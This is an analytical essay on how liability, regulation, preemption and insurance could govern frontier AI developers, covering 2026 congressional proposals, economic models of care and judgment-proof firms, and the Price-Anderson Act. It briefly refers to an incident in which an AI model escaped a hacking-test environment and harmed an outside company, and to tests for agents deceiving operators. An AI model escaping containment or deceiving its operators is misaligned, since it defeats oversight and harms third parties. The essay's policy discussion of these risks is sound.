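| Design | When the company needs permission | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Training licence | Before training | The company cannot train the model |
| Release approval | After testing, before release | The company can train the model but not release it |
| Reporting with a power to block | Never, unless the government objects | The company can release the model |

An understaffed agency will delay safe models under a licensing or approval system, and will let dangerous ones through if it only has the power to block models.

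The July incident counts against any regulatory design that concentrates on release. The harm came from a test, so only a rule about training or testing could have prevented it.

Weil's main objection to all these designs is that nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems safe. Engineers know how to make a nuclear power station safe, so a regulator can tell its owner what to do. He writes that no set of rules for frontier AI would ensure safety "short of enforcing a global ban" on models above some level of capability. He expects regulators' mistakes to hold back more innovation than liability would for the same reduction in risk.

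A supporter of licensing can answer that refusing permission takes less knowledge than designing a safe model, because the regulator can withhold a license until the company proves its model is safe enough. But the regulator still has to know what would count as proof. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* warned that one plan for federal oversight relied on things that did not yet exist, including evaluation methods, ways to measure loss of control, and certified assessors. This gap is the weakest point in the case for regulation. It is also a problem for Weil, because a jury or an insurer estimating the risk of catastrophe would need the same measurements.

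### The proposals in Congress

Most of these disagreements are about facts, such as how often victims can trace an injury, whether small accidents will come before large ones, and how much tests can reveal about a model. Whether Congress will create a capable regulator is a political question. Van der Merwe and colleagues were unsure in 2024 whether or when it would, which is a large part of why they were interested in tort law. Ordinary negligence law already applies to AI companies. Most of Weil's reforms would also need new statutes, but state legislatures could pass many of them without Congress.

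Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, made the most serious attempt at a federal regime in 2026. Their draft would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care" to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how far this power would go. They were also considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

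The draft uses the duty of care from negligence law but would let an official enforce it before anyone is hurt. This partly answers Weil's objection, because the company would have to find the right precautions and defend its choice, so Congress would not have to list them in advance. But at first, neither the company nor the official would know what counts as reasonable.

The senators disagreed about who should run the tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz has spoken of a role for "independent judges". The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new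 Congress in January.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the negotiations over Thune's bill and published her own framework on 7 October. Her central demand is that developers not release the models it covers until an independent audit confirms that the models meet federal standards (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the standards. They would cover development as well as deployment and would have to address AI agents that escape from secure testing environments, so they could apply to a case like the July incident even though the audit is a condition of release.

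Under Sen. Maria Cantwell's framework, government and outside experts would share the testing. A committee aide told Roll Call that national security specialists might test whether a model can help design a biological weapon, while outside testers might check whether agents deceive their operators (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Developers would also have to disclose risks and report safety incidents. The framework contains no bill text and doesn't specify penalties, which the aide said could be civil or criminal. Cantwell's position has moved a long way since earlier in the year, when she co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards.

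Any federal law also raises the question of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The Senate draft would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Grande (2026) reports in *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* that a bipartisan House draft from June would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework*, argues that a federal framework must replace the state rules because a patchwork is costly and confusing. The Institute for Security and Technology worries that if Congress removes state laws first and the federal tests take years to develop, neither level of government will have working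 rules in the meantime.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the 3 November midterms and will take control in January, which could return Cantwell to the chair of the Commerce Committee. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for Senate majority leader, wants to combine regulation and liability. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that Van Hollen would require independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and hold developers liable for their products. Van Hollen was replying to Senator John Hickenlooper, who had asked the next leader for a "day-one plan" for AI regulation and suggested that Congress consider banning AI systems that improve themselves.

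In a letter dated 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold up to 56 Senate seats (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. A mandatory regime would therefore need Republican support, and in October the White House and some Republicans in Congress still preferred voluntary standards.

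## Using both: how compliance with safety rules affects lawsuits

Many people think governments should not have to choose between liability and regulation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, objects to investors who use the case for holding AI companies liable as an argument against regulating them (*Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, 2026). He wants both, and points out that commercial aviation has both. He quotes Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, who says that cars, planes, drugs and financial services all have government standards, checks that companies meet them, investigation of incidents, and liability.

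Marcus had the same argument with Senator Hawley at a hearing in 2023. Hawley said that regulators usually end up serving the industries they oversee, and asked why Congress should not just let people sue. Marcus answered that a lawsuit can take a decade or more. Marcus says Hawley now supports both lawsuits and regulation.

People who want both liability and regulation still have to decide whether someone harmed by a model can sue a developer that followed every rule. If so, the rules are only a minimum. But if compliance protects the developer from lawsuits, the developer has little legal reason to do more than the rules require.

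### Why a safety rule can be lower when victims can sue

The best-known model of joint use is Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Firms in the model differ in how much harm, h, an accident would do. Each firm knows its own h, but the regulator knows only the range, so it has to set one standard for everyone. Liability is strict and lets each firm match its care to its own risk, but it is too weak, because victims sue only with probability q and a firm cannot pay more than its assets, y. A firm facing liability alone therefore chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

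x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where p(x) is the chance of an accident and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. If the firm also faces a standard, it spends whichever is higher, the amount the standard requires or the amount that minimises this sum.

In Shavell's numerical example, the harm a firm's accident would cause (h) is equally likely to be any amount from $10,000 to $100,000. If the regulator acts alone, its best standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care, which suits only a firm of average risk. The table shows what changes when victims can also sue.

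| Firm's assets | Chance of a suit | Better tool if used alone | Best standard with both | Firms that the standard makes more careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those with h below about $13,000 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those with h below about $31,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

Ideally, the most dangerous firm would spend about $92 on safety. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of a suit, the threat of damages makes it spend about $89, whatever the standard. The regulator can therefore lower the standard to $70, which saves the safest firms money. But if meeting the $70 standard protected firms from lawsuits, the most dangerous firm would also spend only $70. Shavell thinks this helps explain why American law generally treats safety rules as minimum requirements and lets victims sue companies that complied.

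His result depends on firms knowing their own risks better than the regulator does, and on victims suing and recovering damages often enough. In the last row of the table, liability is too weak to make any firm do more than the standard requires. Frontier AI may resemble the first row for ordinary accidents and the last row for catastrophes.

Shavell also considers a regulator who knows something about the danger that firms don't. With the figures in the first row, the best standard rises from $70 to $81 if accidents do $10,000 more harm than firms expect. If they do $10,000 less, the best standard is zero, because fear of lawsuits already makes firms careful enough. The best standard for AI companies therefore depends heavily on whether they underestimate their own risks, as van der Merwe and colleagues fear.

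In a 1990 article, Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson assumed that firms cannot predict how much care a court will demand in a negligence case, but do know what a regulator requires. *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges* (De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, 2007) reports the article's argument that this uncertainty can make firms take too little care, and that regulation can correct this, but that the regulator should require less than the ideal level of care. If the regulator required the ideal level, courts would still sometimes wrongly find complying firms negligent, and firms would spend too much on care to avoid this.

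Another economist, Patrick Schmitz, objected that a regulator who knows the ideal level of care could simply require it, making tort law unnecessary. In AI, the courts' standard is unclear, and the regulator's would be too, at least until reliable tests exist.

De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci ask why judges demand more care than regulators do. Suppose a company with assets of $200 million could cause an accident that costs $1 billion, and that a court would find the company negligent if it took less than full precautions. The table gives the costs in millions of dollars.

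| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Chance of an accident | Company's expected cost, including damages | Society's expected cost, including harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9% | 18 | 90 |
| Basic | 12 | 5% | 22 | 62 |
| Full | 20 | 2% | 20 | 40 |

The company takes no precautions, because that costs it only $18 million on average. If a regulator requires at least basic precautions, the company must choose between basic precautions, which cost it $22 million on average, and full precautions, which cost it $20 million, so it takes full precautions. The regulator doesn't need to know the ideal level of care to get this result. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci add that it doesn't have to enforce its rule fully either, because the threat of lawsuits partly motivates the company to comply.

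If compliance with the basic rule blocked lawsuits, the company would spend only $12 million, and society's expected cost would be $62 million instead of $40 million.

The argument works only for companies that can pay much, but not all, of the damages. In this example, a company with less than $160 million would take only basic precautions even with the rule in place, and one with more than about $222 million would take full precautions without it. The company also has to know roughly what a court would consider full precautions, which AI developers do not yet know.

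### What breaking or following a rule does in court

Negligence per se is a rule that breaking a safety law counts as negligence in itself. Most American courts apply it, with these conditions:

- The law is specific enough for a court to use as a standard of conduct.
- The defendant broke it without a good excuse, such as an emergency.
- The law is meant to prevent the kind of harm that happened.
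- The victim is one of the people it is meant to protect.

A victim who shows all this has proved breach but must still prove causation and damage. In a minority of states, the violation is only evidence of negligence or creates a presumption that the defendant can rebut.

If a California law meant to protect other companies had required hacking tests to run on machines with no route to the internet, Hugging Face could have proved breach by showing that OpenAI's test had such a route, without asking a jury what a reasonable AI company would do. A duty to report incidents would help much less, because failing to report an escape, though illegal, does not show that the company was careless in letting the model escape.

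A company that followed the rules can raise a regulatory compliance defence. In most American courts this defence is weak, because following the rules is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the question. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci give the example of a rule that requires a precaution level of 40. A company at 39 is negligent, but one at 40 may still lose if the court thinks a reasonable company would have reached 50. The federal law on car safety states that compliance with its standards does not exempt anyone from liability at common law.

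Legal textbooks often justify negligence per se by saying that judges should respect what elected legislators decided. As De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci point out, this cannot explain why judges may demand more than the legislators did. That power makes more sense if legislators meant to set a minimum and expected lawsuits to add any further requirements.

A legislature can strengthen a company's defence that it followed the safety rules. It can create a rebuttable presumption, under which a compliant company counts as careful unless the victim proves otherwise. It can also create a safe harbour that blocks the claim altogether, usually with exceptions for recklessness or fraud.

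### The argument for letting compliance block lawsuits

In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (2013), the economists Joshua Schwartzstein and Andrei Shleifer argue for a strong defence because companies avoid some useful activities when courts make mistakes. Ramakrishnan's example of a model worth 100 to society and 20 to its developer illustrates this if the unavoidable harm is changed to 50. If courts wrongly find careful developers negligent half the time, the developer expects to pay 25, more than the 20 it would gain. It therefore does not release the model even under a negligence rule, and society loses a net benefit of 50.

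A regulator could check a developer's precautions in advance and protect the developer from lawsuits if the precautions were good enough. Schwartzstein and Shleifer find that compliance should sometimes block liability entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalty. Their argument depends on courts making harmful mistakes, society gaining more from the activity than the company does, and the regulator being able to tell careful companies from careless ones reliably enough. The last condition is the hardest to meet for frontier AI today. A regulator that certified careless developers would remove victims' claims without making anyone safer.

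Dean Ball makes a similar but detailed proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers against them once a year. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from tort suits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models.

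Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, though people can sue a power company whose badly maintained line starts a fire. He argues that a model can help with almost anything a person might do, so almost any misuse is foreseeable and developers could have to pay for a large share of society's crimes. He also expects victims to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. He thinks that if Manus hurt someone, the victim would sue Anthropic even if the startup was more to blame.

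The comparison with a telephone network is weaker than it looks, because a phone company cannot easily tell a fraudulent call from an honest one, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse some requests and can monitor its use. Ball wants developers to do both, and lists these measures among the safeguards his private bodies might require. The disagreement is therefore about whether an auditor should decide beforehand if the safeguards are good enough, or a jury should decide afterwards.

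Many suits would survive under Ball's plan. It would not protect developers that were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, meaning far more careless than ordinary negligence requires. Nor would it block consumer protection, civil rights or other statutory claims, or suits over harm from a developer's own use of its models. Ball's 2025 paper gives the example of a model that escapes its secure environment while the developer is using it and harms outsiders. Hugging Face could therefore still sue OpenAI. But if a criminal used a certified model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could sue only the criminal, who may have no money or be impossible to find.

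Private auditors who compete for customers may be tempted to be lenient with them. Under Ball's proposal, if the commission revokes a negligent auditor's licence, every developer that auditor certified loses its protection, so developers have a reason to avoid lax auditors. But the commission might hesitate to revoke a licence, because doing so would expose careful developers to lawsuits along with careless ones.

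Ball also suggests weaker versions. The protection could stop at $500 million of property damage or at some number of deaths, or certification could create only a presumption of reasonable care. A presumption leaves the final decision to a jury, so it keeps more of the incentive in Shavell's model. However, Ball expects some developers would then decline to join.

*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, considers replacing many tort claims with contracts between AI companies and their customers. AI systems might negotiate these contracts, which could promise to compensate outsiders, but those outsiders would have no say in the terms. The essay acknowledges that contracts alone would probably not deal with catastrophic risks and suggests adding technical standards or collective insurance for them.

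### Preemption and *Monsanto v. Durnell*

Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which federal law overrides conflicting state law, including tort law made by state judges. A compliance defence is usually part of the law that governs the claim, and a state can decide how strong to make it. But if federal law preempts the claim, the state has no choice, and the victim loses even if a jury would have found the company careless.

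Preemption is express if Congress wrote a clause that displaces certain state laws. A court works out what federal law requires, then asks whether the victim's claim would require something that the clause forbids. Without such a clause, preemption can still be implied if a company could not obey both state and federal law, if the claim would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve, or if Congress meant federal law to cover the whole field.

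The U.S. Supreme Court's *Monsanto Company v. John L. Durnell* (2026) shows how much express preemption can limit state lawsuits. Durnell developed cancer after years of using the weedkiller Roundup, and a Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had not warned him of the risk. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, and the federal pesticide law forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones.

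On 25 June 2026 the Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two, as Hjelmaas reports in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, treated the EPA's approval of the label as a federal requirement. Durnell's claim would have required a different label, so federal law displaced it. The Court reversed the judgment in his favour and sent the case back to the Missouri court.

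Durnell's side could argue from the same statute, which forbids companies to sell "misbranded" pesticides and treats inadequate warnings as misbranding. Under another provision, registration with the EPA is not a defence to breaking the law. The majority answered that this provision preserves the EPA's power to enforce the law but does not apply to state tort suits (*SCOTUS Holds FIFRA Expressly Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, argued in dissent that Durnell's claim paralleled the federal duty and added nothing to it.

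*Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (Michigan Public, 2026) cites experts who said that a win for Monsanto could greatly narrow its liability in tens of thousands of other cases. The law firm Dechert expects the Court's reasoning to extend to over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods, because the laws governing them have similar preemption clauses. Claims that do not concern the label are less likely to be preempted. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the Court held that the pesticide law's clause does not cover claims about a product's design or manufacture.

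In an AI law, the wording of a preemption clause can matter as much as the safety rules beside it. If Congress required federal approval before release and copied the clause from the pesticide law, a developer could argue that the approved safeguards were all a state jury could demand, even if the agency had meant them as a minimum. If Congress instead imposed a general duty of care, as the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft would, victims would have a better argument that their negligence claims only repeat the federal duty.

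### What the AI bills would leave standing

California's SB 813 was initially similar to Ball's proposal. Its sponsor was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a March 2025 version that gave developers civil immunity for harm from AI models or applications certified by a private body that the attorney general had designated. This protection was broader than Ball's, which covered only claims over misuse.

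By May 2025 the immunity had become a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Victims could still have sued for negligence, but they would have had to rebut the presumption with evidence that the certified developer was careless.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a heavily amended bill on 9 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January and creates a voluntary system in which independent organisations assess AI models, according to Senator McNerney's office. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a companion law, AB 1405, will require people who carry out certain AI audits to register with the state from 2029. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared another set of state-specific standards.

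Xinhua's account of the signed law mentions no protection from lawsuits. Without such protection, victims can bring the same claims as before, and a developer can show the jury a good assessment as evidence of care. A bad assessment could help the victim by showing that the developer knew about a problem. Developers therefore have a weaker reason to volunteer than they would have had under the 2025 versions.

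Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It covers cases in which a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve a client and the product makes an error. The developer would be immune from civil suits over the error if it had published certain documents about how the model works, how it performed in tests and where it tends to fail. The client could still sue the professional for malpractice, and could sue the developer for recklessness or wilful misconduct. The immunity would not cover suits by consumers who used a chatbot themselves, or by Hugging Face, because it was not the client of a professional using the product.

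The bill calls for developers to disclose weaknesses but not to fix them. This approach makes the most sense if professionals can understand the disclosures and catch the system's errors. A doctor may be able to check a suggested dose, but it is much harder to notice when a system has processed thousands of pages and left out one important fact.

The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 House draft that Grande described, would preempt state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Ordinary negligence law applies to everyone and does not target AI, so on a natural reading most tort suits would survive, including one by Hugging Face. Claims over how a business deployed a model would be even more likely to survive. A state statute that made AI developers strictly liable for their models' conduct would be more likely to be preempted, because a court might decide that it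 targets development.

Developers could cite *Durnell* even against ordinary negligence claims, because the Court treated a damages claim as a state requirement. A developer could argue that a verdict about how it should have trained a model is a state rule on AI development. Congress could prevent this dispute by copying the sentence in the car safety law that preserves common-law claims.

Federal law could make victims' suits harder to win even if it still allowed them. If it displaced a state's rules on how developers must train and test models, breaking those rules would no longer prove negligence. Victims would have to show what reasonable care required without relying on those rules, unless the new federal rules were specific enough to take their place.

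## Harms larger than a company can pay for

A court cannot take more from a company than the company has. This limit is probably the strongest objection to relying on liability for catastrophic risks, because it holds even if the victims can identify the developer and win every lawsuit. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay in full the damages a court could award. Even a rich company can be judgment-proof if it could cause a large enough disaster.

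### How limited assets weaken the incentive to be careful

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects a company's choices. For a company with assets y that could cause harm H, the best spending on precautions, x, still minimises x + p(x)H. Under strict liability, however, the company counts only the smaller of H and y, so it minimises

x + p(x) × min(H, y)

In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that costs $100,000 exactly like one that costs $30,000.

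Suppose an AI developer has $50 billion in assets and a model with a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. A $1 billion precaution that halved that chance would reduce society's expected loss from $10 billion to $5 billion, saving five times its cost. But it would reduce the developer's expected damages only from $0.5 billion to $0.25 billion. The precaution would cost the developer more than it saved unless the developer had at least $200 billion in assets.

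Negligence does better here because a careful developer owes nothing. The precaution saves the developer the whole $0.5 billion, so assets of $100 billion are enough to make the precaution worthwhile. Shavell shows more generally that companies start taking proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability.

| Developer's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does it pay $1 billion for the precaution? |
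|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.5 billion | No |
| $150 billion | $0.75 billion | $1.5 billion | Only under negligence |
| $250 billion | $1.25 billion | $2.5 billion | Yes |

This is a point against Weil's preference for strict liability, but only if courts can tell which precautions a careful developer would have taken.

The developer also has little reason to make a disaster smaller. If a different precaution cut the harm from $1 trillion to $100 billion, the developer would lose its entire $50 billion either way. It will also take on projects that it shouldn't. Even if a regulator forced it to adopt the first precaution, the model would still impose an expected loss of $5 billion, of which the developer would expect to pay $250 million. Shavell points out that safety rules don't stop companies from taking on such projects, because a company that follows the rules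 still doesn't pay for the harm that remains. A licensing authority could stop them by refusing permission for the project.

The economist T. Randolph Beard noticed in 1990 that limited assets can also encourage precautions, since victims cannot later collect money already spent on safety. With such a small chance of disaster, the effect is tiny, raising the developer's saving in the example from $250 million to $255 million. Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon point out in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (1997) that owners can more easily keep money from future victims by paying it to themselves as dividends.

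Companies can arrange to be judgment-proof. In 1990 Congress effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills, and some shippers prepared to split their fleets into companies that each owned a single ship. Van ’t Veld and colleagues report that the share of ocean-going tankers in the US trade that belonged to such companies rose from 29.6% in 1980 to 45.5% in 1991. Most of those years came before the law, so the law cannot explain the whole rise. An AI company could similarly put its riskiest model into a subsidiary with few assets.

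Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. The asbestos maker Johns-Manville went into bankruptcy in 1982 with more than 16,500 lawsuits against it. According to Hou's *Limited Liability* (2023), none of the company's shareholders had to pay victims, and although the company set up a fund of more than $2 billion, by 2019 successful claimants were getting only 5.1% of what they were owed.

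The usual defence of limited liability is that few people would invest in risky ventures if they could lose their homes over them. Hou adds that full liability can make a company too small if much of the benefit of its work goes to outsiders, which resembles Ramakrishnan's argument for negligence. In Hou's model, this second argument weakens as competition grows, because rivals then supply what any one company doesn't. Frontier AI seems to have both large outside benefits and strong competition, so it isn't clear from the model whether limited or full liability is better.

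### What AI developers could pay

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks which AI companies could survive a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that any company can insure commercially. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells AI insurance. The figures below date from the first half of 2025 or shortly before, and AI start-ups' finances change fast.

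| Company | Market value | Yearly revenue | Could it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Low trillions each | Hundreds of billions each | Yes |
| OpenAI | $300 billion | $3.7 billion in 2024 | Only by raising money |
| xAI | $80 billion | About $0.1 billion | Perhaps, with Elon Musk's backing |
| Anthropic | About $60 billion | About $2 billion | Only by raising money |
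| Mistral | About $6 billion | About $0.03 billion | No |

A company can have a high market value and still lack the money to compensate victims. OpenAI, for example, lost about $5 billion in 2024. Market value reflects the profits investors expect, and a disaster could suddenly eliminate those. Most of what AI start-ups own is algorithms, reputation and the knowledge of their staff, who can leave. After a disaster, investors might put in more money to rescue the company, or they might try to sell.

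A disaster can cost far more than $20 billion. Damages from the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster have exceeded $90 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Trout cites a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's in which a major cyberattack costs the US economy $1.1 trillion over five years. A pandemic that killed 100,000 people would reach $1 trillion in damages if courts valued each death at $10 million. Alphabet could pay for damages the size of Fukushima's, but a loss of $1 trillion would exceed the net assets of any company in the table.

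Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have good financial reasons to prevent most accidents, because a careless AI project puts at risk the large profits they earn from advertising, software or shopping. A start-up that makes only AI has no other business to protect. The larger companies' incentive depends on courts being able to reach the parent company's money. Courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and make a parent pay for harm its subsidiary caused, but they rarely do.

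Publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, range from Meta to small companies like Mistral, so some could pay large damages. But a publisher can't recall the weights once they are public and may earn nothing from the copies, whereas a company that runs its model on its own servers can switch it off after the first accident and put money from each use towards damages or insurance. Someone who removes the safeguards from a copy may be anonymous or have no money. If a court decides that this person's misconduct relieves the publisher of responsibility, the victims may get nothing, even if the publisher is very rich.

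### Losses that no payment can repair

With enough money, a developer could pay for any harm a court held it liable for, but human extinction would leave nobody to sue and no court to hear the case. In Shavell's formula, the developer would therefore count the harm from extinction as zero. The same is true of a disaster that destroys the legal system or lets a company's AI, or its owners, ignore court orders.

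Insurance fails here for the same reason. An insurer charges for claims it expects to pay, and it would never have to pay a claim for extinction. Trout agrees that nobody can insure against such losses commercially but expects that work on preventing large, survivable disasters would also make extinction less likely. That seems plausible for some dangers, such as an AI system that escapes its developer's control, but less so for a danger that causes no harm until it is too late to stop. Trout has also suggested that the government could charge developers premiums for uninsurable risks, in effect a tax on risk. Officials would then have to estimate the risk, and Weil prefers liability largely because he doubts they can.

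Of the two tools, only regulation can prevent a harm too large for a company to pay for without a successful lawsuit over a smaller one. Fines, like damages, would be useless after extinction, so regulators would have to use their powers to inspect, set conditions and refuse approval.

### Why owners might be careful anyway

One reply is that a disaster that killed everyone would also kill company leaders, and bankruptcy would not protect them. This surely gives them some reason for care. But a leader who weighs only their own life ignores about eight billion others, and may also think that a rival would build the same system anyway. Anthropic is still building advanced AI, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in an estimate cited by Trout, puts the chance that the technology causes a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%.

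Bankruptcy would cost owners the company's future profits as well as its current assets, so the amount they stand to lose may be closer to its market value. In the example above, if OpenAI's owners expect a disaster to destroy a company worth $300 billion, the precaution saves them an expected $1.5 billion, so they should pay $1 billion for it. At Anthropic's 2025 valuation of $60 billion, the precaution would save its owners only $0.3 billion.

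But a company can also fail because it falls behind its competitors. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose model Trout uses, found that companies take more care than usual if lawsuits are the main threat to their survival, and less if poor profits are. Suppose the $1 billion precaution also delays a release and adds one percentage point to the chance that OpenAI loses the race and fails. The added risk would cost its owners $3 billion in expected value, twice what the precaution saves them. Trout thinks start-ups worry more about being overtaken than about a rare disaster, which is probably right for companies that need new investment every year.

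Another reply is that smaller accidents will come first and make companies careful. Weil's proposal for punitive damages relies on this. The American nuclear industry offers some support. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers paid only about $71 million for claims and litigation, but plant owners saw that one careless operator could turn the public against all of them. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades its members' plants. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation.

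The owners had carried liability insurance for years before the accident and, since 1975, had also been required to help pay for each other's disasters, but apparently neither was enough to make them police one another. The accident led them to do so through the new institute, which was backed by a federal regulator. The institute once got a plant owner's chief executive dismissed by leaking damaging information to the regulator. Nobody can count on an AI disaster being serious enough to prompt similar policing without being catastrophic, or on such a regulator being in place when it happens.

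### When compulsory insurance helps

If a company had to insure against the full harm, it would pay for the risk every year through its premium, whether or not a disaster happened. An insurer that covered the whole $1 trillion in the example would charge $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it, ignoring the insurer's costs. The developer would therefore spend $1 billion on the precaution to save $5 billion in premiums.

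Shavell shows that compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. If it can't, full insurance removes the company's financial reason to take care. His example is an electric utility with $200 million of assets that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. The utility might cut back on training and inspections if its insurer wouldn't notice, whereas without insurance it would at least risk losing its own $200 million.

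The other difficulty is that no insurer sells a $1 trillion policy. Trout estimates the total surplus of American property and liability insurers, the money they hold beyond what they expect to owe, at about $1.1 trillion. If the developer bought $20 billion of cover that paid out after its own $50 billion had run out, the precaution would lower its premium by $0.1 billion. With the $0.25 billion it saves in damages, the developer would save $0.35 billion in total, far less than the precaution's $1 billion cost.

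Trout had earlier argued for insurance mainly as a cure for judgment-proof companies, and was surprised to conclude that this is not where it would help most. The bigger benefit could come from insurers acting as private regulators. They can inspect a company, refuse to cover it without certain safeguards, and pay for safety research that no single developer would fund because its rivals would also benefit. Insurance can also make companies careless, so Trout looks for the conditions under which the good effects win:

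- The possible accidents are rare, very large and harm outsiders. Customers already punish a company for everyday failures.
- A few big companies buy the cover, so the insurer can afford to study each one.
- The insurer specialises in the industry. Best of all is a mutual, which belongs to the companies it insures.
- One insurer covers the whole industry, so a competitor cannot profit from the research it pays for.
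- Liability is clear and preferably strict. Otherwise insurers may find it cheaper to help their clients win lawsuits, for example by keeping damaging information hidden, than to prevent harm.

Little of this is true of AI today. Existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure and nuclear or radiological harm. Trout would therefore require each of the few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, which insurers could not exclude. Developers could not use a "captive", an insurer owned by its only customer, because it would be unlikely to challenge its parent. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million, so the government would press developers to set up a mutual insurer and threaten to make insurers form a joint pool if the developers didn't.

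The evidence that insurers could estimate these risks is mixed. Trout finds that they have priced known dangers such as cyberattacks fairly well. In 2017, a year with two huge attacks, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums. But the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the lockdowns of 2020 caught many insurers unprepared, and a new kind of AI disaster might do the same. Trout also agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that insurers will struggle to tell careful AI developers from careless ones. Insurers could still charge more to companies that use AI on a larger scale or in more dangerous settings, which would discourage some risky activity but would not reward better safeguards.

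### The Price-Anderson Act

The nuclear industry has faced this problem since the 1950s, when companies were reluctant to build reactors because an accident might bankrupt them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability and guarantees that some money will be available for victims. It has extended the Act several times, most recently until the end of 2065. For large reactors, which include every commercial reactor now running in the United States, the money for victims comes in layers.

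| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the plant where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Pooled payments | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% | The same owners, up to $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion |
| Anything more | Whoever Congress decides should pay | Not fixed |

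The industry's liability thus stops at about $16.3 billion. Owners pay into the pool only after an accident, at no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full pool would take more than six years. After a severe release of radiation, owners must give up most of their legal defences, which brings the system close to strict liability.

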